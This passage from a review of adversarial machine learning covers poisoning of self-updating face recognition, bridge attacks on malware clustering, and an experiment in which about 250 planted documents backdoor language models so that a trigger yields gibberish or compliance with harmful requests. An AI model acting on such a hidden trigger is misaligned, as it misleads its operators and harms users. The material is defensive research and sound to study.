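| 2 | 2.40 | 0.88 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 4 | 3.46 | 2.15 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 6 | 4.98 | 3.57 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 11 | 5.00 | 5.00 | Accepted | Rejected |

After four pictures both the attacker and the victim can log in, and after six the victim can't. From the seventh picture on, the attacker no longer needs a fake, because her own face is close enough to update the template.

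Roli and colleagues report a simulation with one attacker and one victim that had similar results. About halfway through the attack, the system already accepted the attacker's own face with high probability. It also accepted the victim less and less often. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the attack still worked but took more submissions, 14 in total.

One pair can't show how often such attacks succeed. The number of submissions depends on how different the two faces are, and this pair may have been unusually easy or hard.

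### All the pairs

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues had already run a fuller experiment in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012). They took 60 webcam pictures of each of 40 people and simulated each person attacking every other, for 1,560 pairs. The attackers had perfect knowledge, and each template started as the average of ten pictures. Without an attack, the system accepted about 1% of impostors.

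After five fake faces, the system accepted the attacker's own face 10% to 20% of the time, depending on the victim. After ten, it did so close to 50% of the time for most victims. Most attacks replaced the template completely within 10 to 20 submissions. The victims' own acceptance rate hardly changed after five submissions but fell significantly after ten, so an attacker who stopped early could have gone unnoticed.

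The system performed poorly even before the attack. It rejected several users more than half the time because their pictures varied so much. The update threshold was also so strict that most users' genuine pictures never updated their templates, so these users were exposed to the attack without benefiting from self-update. The simulation also left out logins by the victim during the attack, which would have pulled the template back.

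Biggio and colleagues also tried a template that averages every picture the system has ever accepted, so that each new one counts for less. The number of submissions needed to replace such a template grows exponentially with the distance between the two faces, whereas it grows only in proportion to that distance when the template averages a fixed number of pictures. In the constructed example, the attacker would need 62 submissions instead of 11 to move the template all the way to 5, but only 10 to move it to 2, where the system starts to accept her. In the experiment, too, complete replacement took far longer, but the attacker's acceptance rate still rose significantly after a few submissions. A template that adapts slowly is therefore safer, but it also keeps up less well with real changes in the user's appearance.

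In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) extended the attack to systems that store several templates per user, to other ways of comparing faces, and to attackers with more realistic knowledge. They report that it still succeeded.

### An attacker in coloured glasses

Other researchers then tested the idea on modern face recognition, in which a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues attacked such a system by adding a single crafted image to its training data. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) returned to self-update and assumed an attacker who can reach the system only through its camera.

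Lovisotto and colleagues object to the capability that earlier work gave the attacker. If she can show the camera any image without triggering its checks for fake faces, she can log in whenever she wants with a printed photograph of the victim, so she doesn't need to poison anything. The objection is slightly overstated, because being able to log in without a fake would still be useful to her. But the earlier simulations did assume precise control over the system's input.

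The attacker shows the camera her real face and wears glasses with coloured frames, which cover about 9% of the picture. She has one photograph of the victim and doesn't know the template. An algorithm designs a series of frames, each making her look a little more like the victim to the network. She starts with the frames that change her appearance least while still getting her accepted, and needs less disguise as the template shifts towards her own face. To guess which frames will work first, she practises on other people's pictures. The system accepted at least 79% of these first guesses.

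The researchers ran the attack on 1,000 pairs of people and three networks. The system started with ten pictures of the victim, added every picture it accepted and never discarded any. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three networks when the attacker knew the network.

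| What the system compares a new picture with | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The closest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A boundary around the stored pictures (one-class SVM) | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Comparing with the closest picture is the most dangerous choice because one planted picture can produce a match regardless of the other stored pictures. Averaging slows the attacker down but doesn't stop her. This system used the same threshold for acceptance and for updates, which probably helped her. Lovisotto and colleagues say current products generally do the same.

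In the study by Lovisotto and colleagues, poisoning barely changed how often the system rejected victims. They report that in the 2013 study of face templates, the system rejected victims more than 40% of the time after five fake faces and more than 90% after ten. They attribute the difference mainly to their system's starting with more pictures and keeping the old ones. Locking out the victim is therefore a consequence of one update rule and not of poisoning in general.

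When the attacker didn't know the network and designed her glasses on a different one, she succeeded in only 5% to 30% of cases, depending on the combination, after ten attempts. In most failures the system never accepted any of her glasses, so the template never started to move. These figures are still somewhat generous, because the attacker practised her first guesses on the real system. The study also added the glasses to photographs by computer instead of having people wear printed pairs in front of a camera, where lighting and angle would have made the attack harder to control.

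### Detecting a template that drifts

A poisoned template moves steadily in one direction, and two defences check for this movement. *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) describes one of them, template sanitization, from the Cagliari group. The system stores the template from a few updates ago and restores it if the current template has moved more than a set distance away. In a test on one attacker and one victim, this caught the attack after four updates. Russu concedes that an attacker can get past the defence by taking smaller steps, though this requires many more submissions.

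Lovisotto and colleagues point out that growing a moustache also moves a user's template consistently in one direction, and that the earlier work had not measured how many such changes the defence would undo. They propose comparing the directions of consecutive updates instead. If x is the current template and a and b are two consecutive new pictures, the system calculates the cosine of the angle between x − a and x − b. The cosine is close to 1 when both pictures move the template in the same direction, and the system removes both pictures if it exceeds a chosen limit.

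They tested this on more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. When they set the limit so that the detector missed poisoned updates at the same rate as it flagged genuine ones, that rate was between 5% and 8% overall, and between 11% and 15% for people wearing glasses or sunglasses. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second planted picture, when the system still accepted the attacker's own face less than 6% of the time.

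The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. An attacker who did might wait for the victim to log in between her own submissions, so that no two consecutive updates were hers, or take a less direct route. The published tests do not show either defence stopping these tactics.

### Why clustering has nothing clean to compare with

Security companies use clustering because they receive far more new malware than analysts can study by hand. They run each file in a closed environment, record what it does and group the files that behave alike. An analyst can then work on whole families of malware.

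Clustering uses no labels, so a designer can't test it against labeled examples, as they could with a spam filter. It only groups the files it receives, including any that an attacker planted. If the groups change, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is an attack or a new family of malware.

The attacker model needs some changes for clustering. In classification, an integrity violation means getting a malicious item classified as legitimate. Clustering generally has no legitimate or malicious class, so *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) redefines an integrity violation as moving particular items into another group while leaving the rest of the grouping alone. An availability violation changes the whole grouping as much as possible. Clustering also has no separate test phase, so an attacker has to influence the data that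 the algorithm groups.

For the availability attack, the objective compares the groups formed by the original files before and after the attacker adds hers:

W = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

Y has a row for each original file and a column for each group, with a 1 where the file belongs to the group. YYᵀ has a 1 for every pair of files in the same group. Y′ is the same table as Y after the attack, without the planted files. W is the square root of the number of entries that differ between YYᵀ and Y′Y′ᵀ, so it grows as the attack groups together or separates more pairs of files.

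### Bridging two groups

The researchers attacked single-linkage clustering, which is common in security work. The algorithm starts with every item in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until the remaining gaps exceed a cutoff. It measures the gap between two groups as the distance between their closest members.

That makes it easy for an attacker to build a bridge between two groups. Suppose six files lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, and the cutoff is 2. The algorithm finds two groups of three, because the gap between 2 and 5 is too wide. An attacker plants one file at 3.5. It is 1.5 from each group, so all the files merge into one. Nine of the fifteen pairs of original files were in separate groups and are now in the same one. Each pair appears twice in the table, so W is √18, or about 4.2.

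The operator could undo this by lowering the cutoff to just under 1.5. But if the attacker plants two files, at 3 and 4, every gap on the line is 1. Any cutoff low enough to separate the two groups then also splits each group into single files.

Finding the exact best set of planted files is too hard, so Biggio and colleagues add them one at a time. The k groups have k − 1 shortest connections between them, and the midpoint of each is a candidate for the next file. The attacker, who has perfect knowledge, picks the midpoint that most increases W, or an estimate of W, and repeats. The algorithm is allowed to use whichever cutoff brings the result closest to the original grouping. A real operator could not do that without knowing the original grouping, so this attack should do at least as much damage in practice.

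One experiment used 475 malware samples, each described by six measurements of its network traffic. Under the most effective attacks, planted samples making up about 5% of the data raised the number of groups from about 9 to between 20 and 25. Samples planted at random had no effect, because the algorithm put each of them in a group of its own.

The effect was more extreme on 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6. An attacker who controlled only 0.2% of the data, about two images, could split the three groups into 100 clusters, the most the researchers allowed. The clusters rarely mixed different digits, though, so an analyst could still have recognised what was in each.

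In the integrity attack, the researchers altered 100 images of the digit 3 so that the algorithm would group them with the 6s. Moderate changes worked, but larger ones made some of the 3s separate again. With moderate changes, a few altered images linked the others to the 6s, but larger changes moved those few too close to the 6s to do this.

### Poisoning a real malware tool

An attacker can use a bridge halfway between two lists of numbers only if she can build a file that matches it. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem for Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by the system calls it makes. Each feature records whether a type of call occurs, so it has no halfway value. The attacker instead takes an existing piece of malware and adds calls that occur in a neighbouring group until it is about equally far from both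 groups. She never removes calls, so the malware still works.

The first data set held 3,131 samples collected up to 2009. The researchers used half to set the cutoff and attacked the other half. Planted samples amounting to 2% of the data, or roughly 30 files, reduced the number of groups from 40 to 5. At 5%, all the samples were in one group. The groups merged instead of breaking up as they had in the earlier study, apparently because the tool kept its cutoff fixed.

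On 657 samples from 2013, the attack did less damage and stopped working before all the groups had merged, because the candidate bridges were too far from the groups they had to connect. Biggio and colleagues suggest that this data set gave the attacker fewer features to change, but the difference (78 features, against 85 in the older set) seems too small to explain much.

The Malheur experiments also used a simplified version of the tool. It analysed single calls instead of sequences and left out a shortcut that groups representative samples first, which would have required a different attack. The attacker again had perfect knowledge, including the cutoff. The results are therefore strong evidence against single-linkage clustering but weaker evidence about Malheur as people run it. The 2013 study suggests that algorithms based on averages might resist bridges better, but neither study tested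 a defence.

### How the three components compare

| | Feature selection | Face template | Malware clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Up to 20% of the training files | The pictures she submits in the victim's name | A few per cent of the files |
| How her samples get labels | The simulation gives them the labels she needs | The system treats any picture that passes the threshold as the victim | They need none |
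| Feedback during the attack | None | Acceptance or rejection of each picture | None from a real system |
| Assumption that matters most | Her files get the right labels | Her altered face passes the camera and the update threshold | She knows where the groups come closest |

Mistakes are easier to correct in the attack on templates than in the other two because the attacker gets feedback. If she misjudges a pair of glasses, she finds out at once and can try another. But if the system has a stricter threshold for updates than for acceptance, she can't tell whether an accepted picture also changed the template. Each failure is also risky, since many systems ask for a PIN after several rejections. An attacker who plants files in a collection risks less per file, but she may never learn whether they had any effect.

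Surrogate data may also be less useful against clustering than they were against the PDF detector. A bridge depends on the two closest members of neighbouring groups, and these are likely to be different files in another sample. An attacker with surrogate data could therefore build a bridge in the wrong place. Both clustering studies leave testing this to future work.

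## Whether the predicted attacks arrived, and what the models miss

Between 2013 and 2015 the Cagliari group and its partners published several forecasts of attacks. Enough time has passed to compare them with later evidence.

### Five forecasts

In 2013 Roli and colleagues expected attackers to fake biometric traits beyond faces and fingerprints, and people on watch lists to evade face recognition in surveillance video. They thought clustering software would very likely become a target soon, because companies were using it to make sense of ever more data. They also suggested that attackers might combine small attacks on several components. In 2015 Xiao and colleagues, citing a workshop held two years earlier, added that poisoning could become the most relevant threat to data-driven systems in the coming years.

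None of these forecasts gives a date or a number, so only a rough grading is possible. A dash in the table marks a gap in the evidence considered here, and such cases may still exist.

| Forecast | Shown by the forecasters | Shown by other researchers | Documented in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking of more biometric traits | Only for faces and fingerprints | Yes, for speech and gait | Reported for faces by 2013; – for speech and gait |
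| Evasion of watch-list face recognition | No | Makeup and hairstyles proposed | Hats and glasses often enough in 2013 |
| Attacks on clustering | Yes | – | – |
| Combined attacks on several components | No | In part | – |
| Poisoning as the leading threat | That it works, not that it leads | That it works, many times | – |

The forecasters' demonstrations are weak evidence of foresight, because they had often carried out an attack before predicting it. Roli and colleagues had already attacked clustering. Xiao and colleagues cite successful poisoning attacks on spam filters from 2008 and on network traffic detectors from 2009. They also considered poisoning a realistic threat to existing services such as PDFrate, which could ask users to check its verdicts and learn from their answers.

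The biometric forecast extended an existing trend. By 2013, many reports had described fake biometric traits, including a printed photograph that fooled a face recognition system. The European research project TABULA RASA had also defeated systems that recognise people by their speech or their walk.

Roli and colleagues wrote that researchers had paid little attention to how people evade watch lists because it was too easy. A hat or a pair of glasses was often enough. More elaborate methods, such as the makeup and hairstyles proposed by a project called CV Dazzle, were only beginning to appear. By this reasoning, attackers adopt a sophisticated method only when the simple ones stop working.

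Duddu and colleagues' experiments on collusion support the forecast about combined attacks only in part, because they did not test stealth.

### Poisoning at the scale of language models

The poisoning forecast has the most support from later evidence. Xiao and colleagues expected the threat to grow especially with "big data". The obvious reason to doubt this was that a larger dataset makes the attack harder if the attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data. In the PDF experiment, 5% poisoning meant about 15 files. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), even 0.1% would mean about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

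Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of training data that is poisoned matters. Their attacker tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

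The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 planted documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of planted documents also mattered more than their percentage in two smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

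This differs from LASSO, where a planted file changes the same averages as every genuine file, so its effect shrinks as the collection grows. A trigger phrase presumably occurs in almost no genuine text, so training on clean data does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. Either effect could explain why dilution mattered so little.

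The study shows that poisoning can work at this scale, but it does not document a real attack. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to publish them where a developer collects text and get them past any filters. Earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues judged this to be practical. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a current commercial model, so the constant number of poisoned documents may not hold for the largest ones.

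### What the incident record can show

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned 2 results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. In slides about the paper, Apruzzese says the search found no evidence of real incidents caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. The search is little help in judging the 2015 forecast because neither term refers specifically to poisoning and the results date from August 2022.

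Surveys show what practitioners worry about, which is not evidence that attacks have occurred. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and were mainly concerned about poisoning. In the same year, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. Yet when other researchers interviewed practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general response was "Why do so?"

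A lack of reported poisoning would not be strong evidence against the forecast. A poisoning attack enters the public record only if somebody notices the damage, traces it to planted data and reports it. An evasion attack at least leaves behind the email or file that got through. Poisoned feature selection may look like retraining that went badly, and a backdoor can pass every ordinary test because those tests don't include the trigger.

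If operators detected and reported 5% of poisoning attacks, twenty attacks would produce no reports 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If they reported half, the chance of no reports would be about one in a million. Without knowing the detection rate, nobody can tell whether an absence of reports means that poisoning is rare or that it goes undetected. But forecasters can't treat possible undetected attacks as evidence for their prediction, so the claim that poisoning became the leading threat remains unproven.

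### The objection that real attackers use cheaper methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most attackers don't need the methods that researchers study. Attackers weigh costs against benefits, as businesses do, and guesswork or domain knowledge often takes fewer resources than optimisation.

The main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector examines screenshots with several image classifiers and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. There were 9,174 such cases in July 2022. Two of the researchers looked through them and stopped about halfway, when they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

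The tricks on these pages were simple. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Many of these tricks cause OCR software to misread the text, as the image spammers' noise did in 2006. Designers who anticipated attacks on OCR in 2006 would therefore have predicted the target correctly, even though the phishers didn't use calculations to design their tricks.

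The sample includes only pages about which the detector was uncertain. If an attacker optimised a page to look harmless, the detector might have classified it as harmless with confidence, and the analysts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that it is extremely difficult to tell from a finished page whether its maker used gradients or guessed.

A competition in 2021 provides evidence about costs. Contestants altered ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, until seven detectors each rated them less than 10% likely to be phishing. Four teams succeeded with every page and detector:

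| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42, used detailed knowledge of HTML |
| 2nd | 343 | – |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winning attack used the fewest queries, but it may have taken far more working time than the fourth-place attack. The winners waited to see what the other teams did, so 42 days overstates their effort. An attacker model that measures effort only in queries could still predict the wrong attack.

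Attackers can also learn less from real systems than many simulations assume. At Facebook, the classifier that examines a post's content is the last of four layers. The others check whether software is automating the action, whether the account got its access legitimately and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. A blocked attacker doesn't learn which layer stopped her, and she may get different responses to the same post. An attack that needs thousands of quick test queries, as some attacks on spam filters did, would first have to get past the automation check.

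Research on attacks and defences has concentrated on settings other than malware, phishing and intrusion detection. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 5% dealt with any of those three areas, while 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images. More than a quarter did not mention costs.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders aren't meant to query these detectors and can't see their gradients. But the paper's claim that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients against such detectors relies on Apruzzese and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

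### Whether the worst case is still worth testing

A designer who accepts these points can still simulate an attacker with perfect knowledge to find out how bad an attack could be, and Apruzzese and colleagues agree that this is appropriate in research. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker without gradients could make random changes to a file, measure their effect and keep the best ones. Gradients would then mainly be a quicker way for researchers to find weaknesses that an attacker could find by trial and error.

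How well this reply works depends on how the designer uses the result. The worst-case test was useful for choosing among the eight spam filters, even if few spammers would ever know the weights, because choosing the filter that was hardest to evade gave up almost no accuracy.

The reply is weaker when real attackers make changes that the model doesn't allow. A simulation that allows only faint changes to a logo can't be used to set an upper limit on the harm from removing the company's name. Real phishers did this, and it is easier than making faint changes.

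Preparing for the worst case can also backfire, as it did with the face and fingerprint rule designed to resist perfect fakes.

If a defence costs money, the designer also needs to know how likely the attack is. Apruzzese and colleagues propose estimating this from the attacker's costs and benefits, combining it with the damage to get the risk, and comparing the risk with the cost of the defence. Suppose an attack would cost a company $1 million and a defence that prevents it costs $50,000 a year. The defence pays for itself if the attack has more than a 5% chance of happening each year. A simulation can help to estimate the damage, but not the likelihood of the attack.

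An attack that is rare because it takes expertise may quickly become common, even if the system it targets doesn't change. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the optimisation takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark. Once someone has built such a tool, others can use it without understanding it. In 2013, Roli and colleagues already described tools that let unskilled attackers produce new variants of existing threats.

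### Learning from attacks instead of predicting them

A defender who can't estimate these probabilities could wait to see which attacks occur and then respond. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that under certain conditions this works almost as well as planning ahead.

They represent a system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and then into the database behind it. She earns a reward for each part she reaches. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and money spent on a step makes it more expensive for her to use. The game then repeats:

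1. The defender divides the budget.
2. The attacker, who can see how the defender divided it, chooses a route.
3. The defender learns which steps she used and how hard they are to defend.

The reactive defender starts without knowing any of the steps. After each attack, the defender shifts part of the budget towards the steps used in that attack and earlier ones. This defender is compared with a proactive one who knows the whole system in advance but has to choose one division of the budget and keep it.

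Barth and colleagues prove that the attacker's average extra profit against the reactive defender is at most

B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + s) / T

Here B is the budget, E is the number of steps, T is the number of attacks, and s is the average of 1/w, where w measures how hard each step is to defend. For 20 steps with w = 1, the limit is 16% of the budget per attack after 100 attacks and 1.3% after 10,000. The reactive defender makes large mistakes early on, but their effect on the average shrinks as attacks accumulate.

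A reactive defender can do better than a proactive one who is wrong about what the attacker wants. Suppose there are ten equally difficult targets and only one is valuable to the attacker. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one will divide the budget equally, so attacking the valuable target takes only a tenth of the effort it would if the whole budget protected it. A reactive defender learns which target the attacker wants by seeing where she attacks.

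In another example, the defender has a budget of 9 and two targets worth 1 and 10 to the attacker. If the attacker maximises profit, the best defence is to spend the whole budget on the second target, which leaves her a profit of 1 from either. But if she maximises her return on what she spends, this defence is disastrous, because attacking the first target costs her nothing. The reactive method works against both kinds of attacker.

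Barth and colleagues had the security budget of a whole company in mind. Applying their conditions to learning systems takes some extrapolation:

| Condition | Evading a spam filter | Poisoning training data |
|---|---|---|
| No single attack is catastrophic | Usually true, since one missed email rarely does much harm | Depends on the system, as a backdoor could do great harm the first time someone uses it |
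| The defender can move resources without penalty | Largely true of retraining, but not of building a new component such as OCR | Often false if the operator has to find the planted data and retrain a large model |
| The defender sees how each attack worked | Often true, because users report spam | Often false, because the planted data may never come to light |
| There are many attacks to learn from | True | Unknown |

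Poisoning is a further problem. In the game, the defender always gets a true account of the last attack, but a learning system learns about attacks from data that the attacker may be manipulating. False reports poison a spam filter that relies on reports to catch new tricks, so the attacker can exploit the operator's method of reacting.

Barth and colleagues' theorem therefore gives much stronger support for a reactive defence against ordinary spam than against poisoning. They acknowledge that a defender can't learn from a catastrophic attack in time, because there is no next round. For the other cases, they recommend building tools to detect attacks, organising to respond quickly, and gradually giving older attacks less weight instead of overreacting to the latest one.

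### Components, goals and attackers left off the list

A designer who plans ahead can easily leave components of the system out of the attacker model. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues write in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that the vast majority of research on adversarial examples examines neural networks on their own rather than the products that contain them.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe attacks that succeed even though the model works correctly. In one, the software that prepares a picture for the classifier changes what the picture shows, so the classifier labels the altered picture correctly but the system gets the original wrong. In another, researchers made self-driving cars stop by showing them flat images of people. The cars were designed to give priority to human shapes, so they did what their developers intended. An objective function that counts misclassified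 inputs would give both attacks a score of zero.

Designers may also fail to anticipate an attacker's goal. Kluss and Bunzel (2026) study continual learning, in which a system learns from a series of data sets without starting over, in *Catastrophic Learning*. Earlier attacks were meant to make such systems forget what they had learned. Kluss and Bunzel's attacker tries to stop the system from learning something it hasn't yet encountered, a goal they believe nobody had studied before.

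In one version of the attack, a system learns handwritten digits in order. While it is learning the digit 2, the attacker labels pictures of 2s as 9s. When the system reaches the real 9s, they conflict with what it has learned about that label. An operator who checks only for damage to what the system learned earlier may miss the attack, because its main effect comes later. Kluss and Bunzel tried six such attacks on three learning methods in more than 4,480 simulations and report that the methods were highly vulnerable.

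The existing attacker model can describe this goal as an availability violation, with an objective function that measures errors on the future data. The idea of measuring future learning was missing. A general vocabulary makes a new attack easier to describe, but someone has to think of the attack first.

Several attackers may also act at once without the collusion that Duddu and colleagues studied. Barth and colleagues show that, in their game, one attacker who chooses her routes at random can represent several uncoordinated attackers. This works because an attack in their game leaves the system unchanged for the next attacker, whereas a poisoning attack changes it.

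The attack on the PDF detector raises its threshold by filling the 100 places for blocked harmless files. An attacker who plants 40 files leaves 60 places for the original ones. If three attackers independently plant 40 files each, they fill every place, and the threshold rises above the scores of all the original files. A designer who tested only one attacker with a limit of 40 files would underestimate this effect.

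### Inferring the attacker from her attacks

Defenders can also infer an attacker's characteristics from her attacks instead of guessing them. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by her knowledge, capability and objective, much as Biggio and colleagues do. Choi and colleagues' software takes a set of observed evasion attacks and searches for the characteristics under which the attacker's best attacks would be closest to the observed ones.

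Different attackers can make the same change for different reasons. Suppose a filter has weights of 2.0 for "cheap" and 1.5 for "pills" and a constant of −2.0, so an email with both words scores 1.5. The operator sees a spammer disguise "cheap", which lowers the score to −0.5 and gets her email through. At least three kinds of spammer would do this:

- One knows the weights but can change only one word.
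- One can change both words but wrongly believes that "pills" has no weight.
- One knows the weights and could change both words, but wants "pills" to stay readable for her customers.

The three spammers differ in capability, knowledge and objective, respectively. If the operator changes the weights to 1.0 for "cheap" and 2.5 for "pills", the first spammer will disguise "pills" instead and get through with a score of −1.0. The other two can't get a score below 0.5 without changing "pills". Knowing which of the three sent the first email would help the operator predict the next move, but the operator can't tell from that email.

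Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. They show that for any attack and any two of the three characteristics, some choice of the third makes that attack the best one. When the third is the objective, their proof assumes that the model's matrix of weights is invertible, which requires as many outputs as features. That part of the proof therefore doesn't cover a spam filter with a single score.

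Their experiments separate two kinds of success. Reconstruction means finding an attacker who would behave like the real one, and recovery means finding the real one's characteristics. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the defender's initial guess. These are results on artificial data:

| Model and number of features | Reconstruction | Capability | Objective | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
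| Linear, 2 | At least 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Linear, 16 | At least 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Polynomial, 12 | At least 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Polynomial, 16 | At least 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64–0.72 |

For linear models, recovering the attacker's capability became almost impossible as the number of features grew, even though the defender had some advance information about it. A linear model often has the same best attack for every input, so seeing more attacks adds little information. The best attack on a polynomial model varies with the input, so each attack provides new evidence. But increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely improved the estimate of what the attacker knew. On real data, the recovered estimate was sometimes much worse than the initial guess, although the software reproduced the attacks perfectly.

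The inferred attacker can still be useful for defence. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist her and measured the improvement as a share of what they could have achieved by knowing the real attacker. The share was 89% to 100% when they inferred the attacker's knowledge, and 72% to 105% when they inferred her objective. In the second case, a defender with the same background information who had seen no attacks achieved 15% to 20%.

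These are large shares of small improvements. On a breast cancer data set, for example, even perfect information about the attacker raised the probability that the model gave to the correct class by only 0.04. For the attacker's capability, the possible improvement was generally too small for the benefit to be measured reliably.

The defender in these experiments also had information that the software needs and a real defender may lack: the general mathematical form of the attacker's characteristics, and each input as it was before the attack. The operator of a spam filter could guess that "che4p" was once "cheap", but usually has no original version of a disguised malicious file. Choi and colleagues studied only attacks on trained models and left poisoning to future work. With poisoning, the operator would first have to identify the training samples the attacker had planted.
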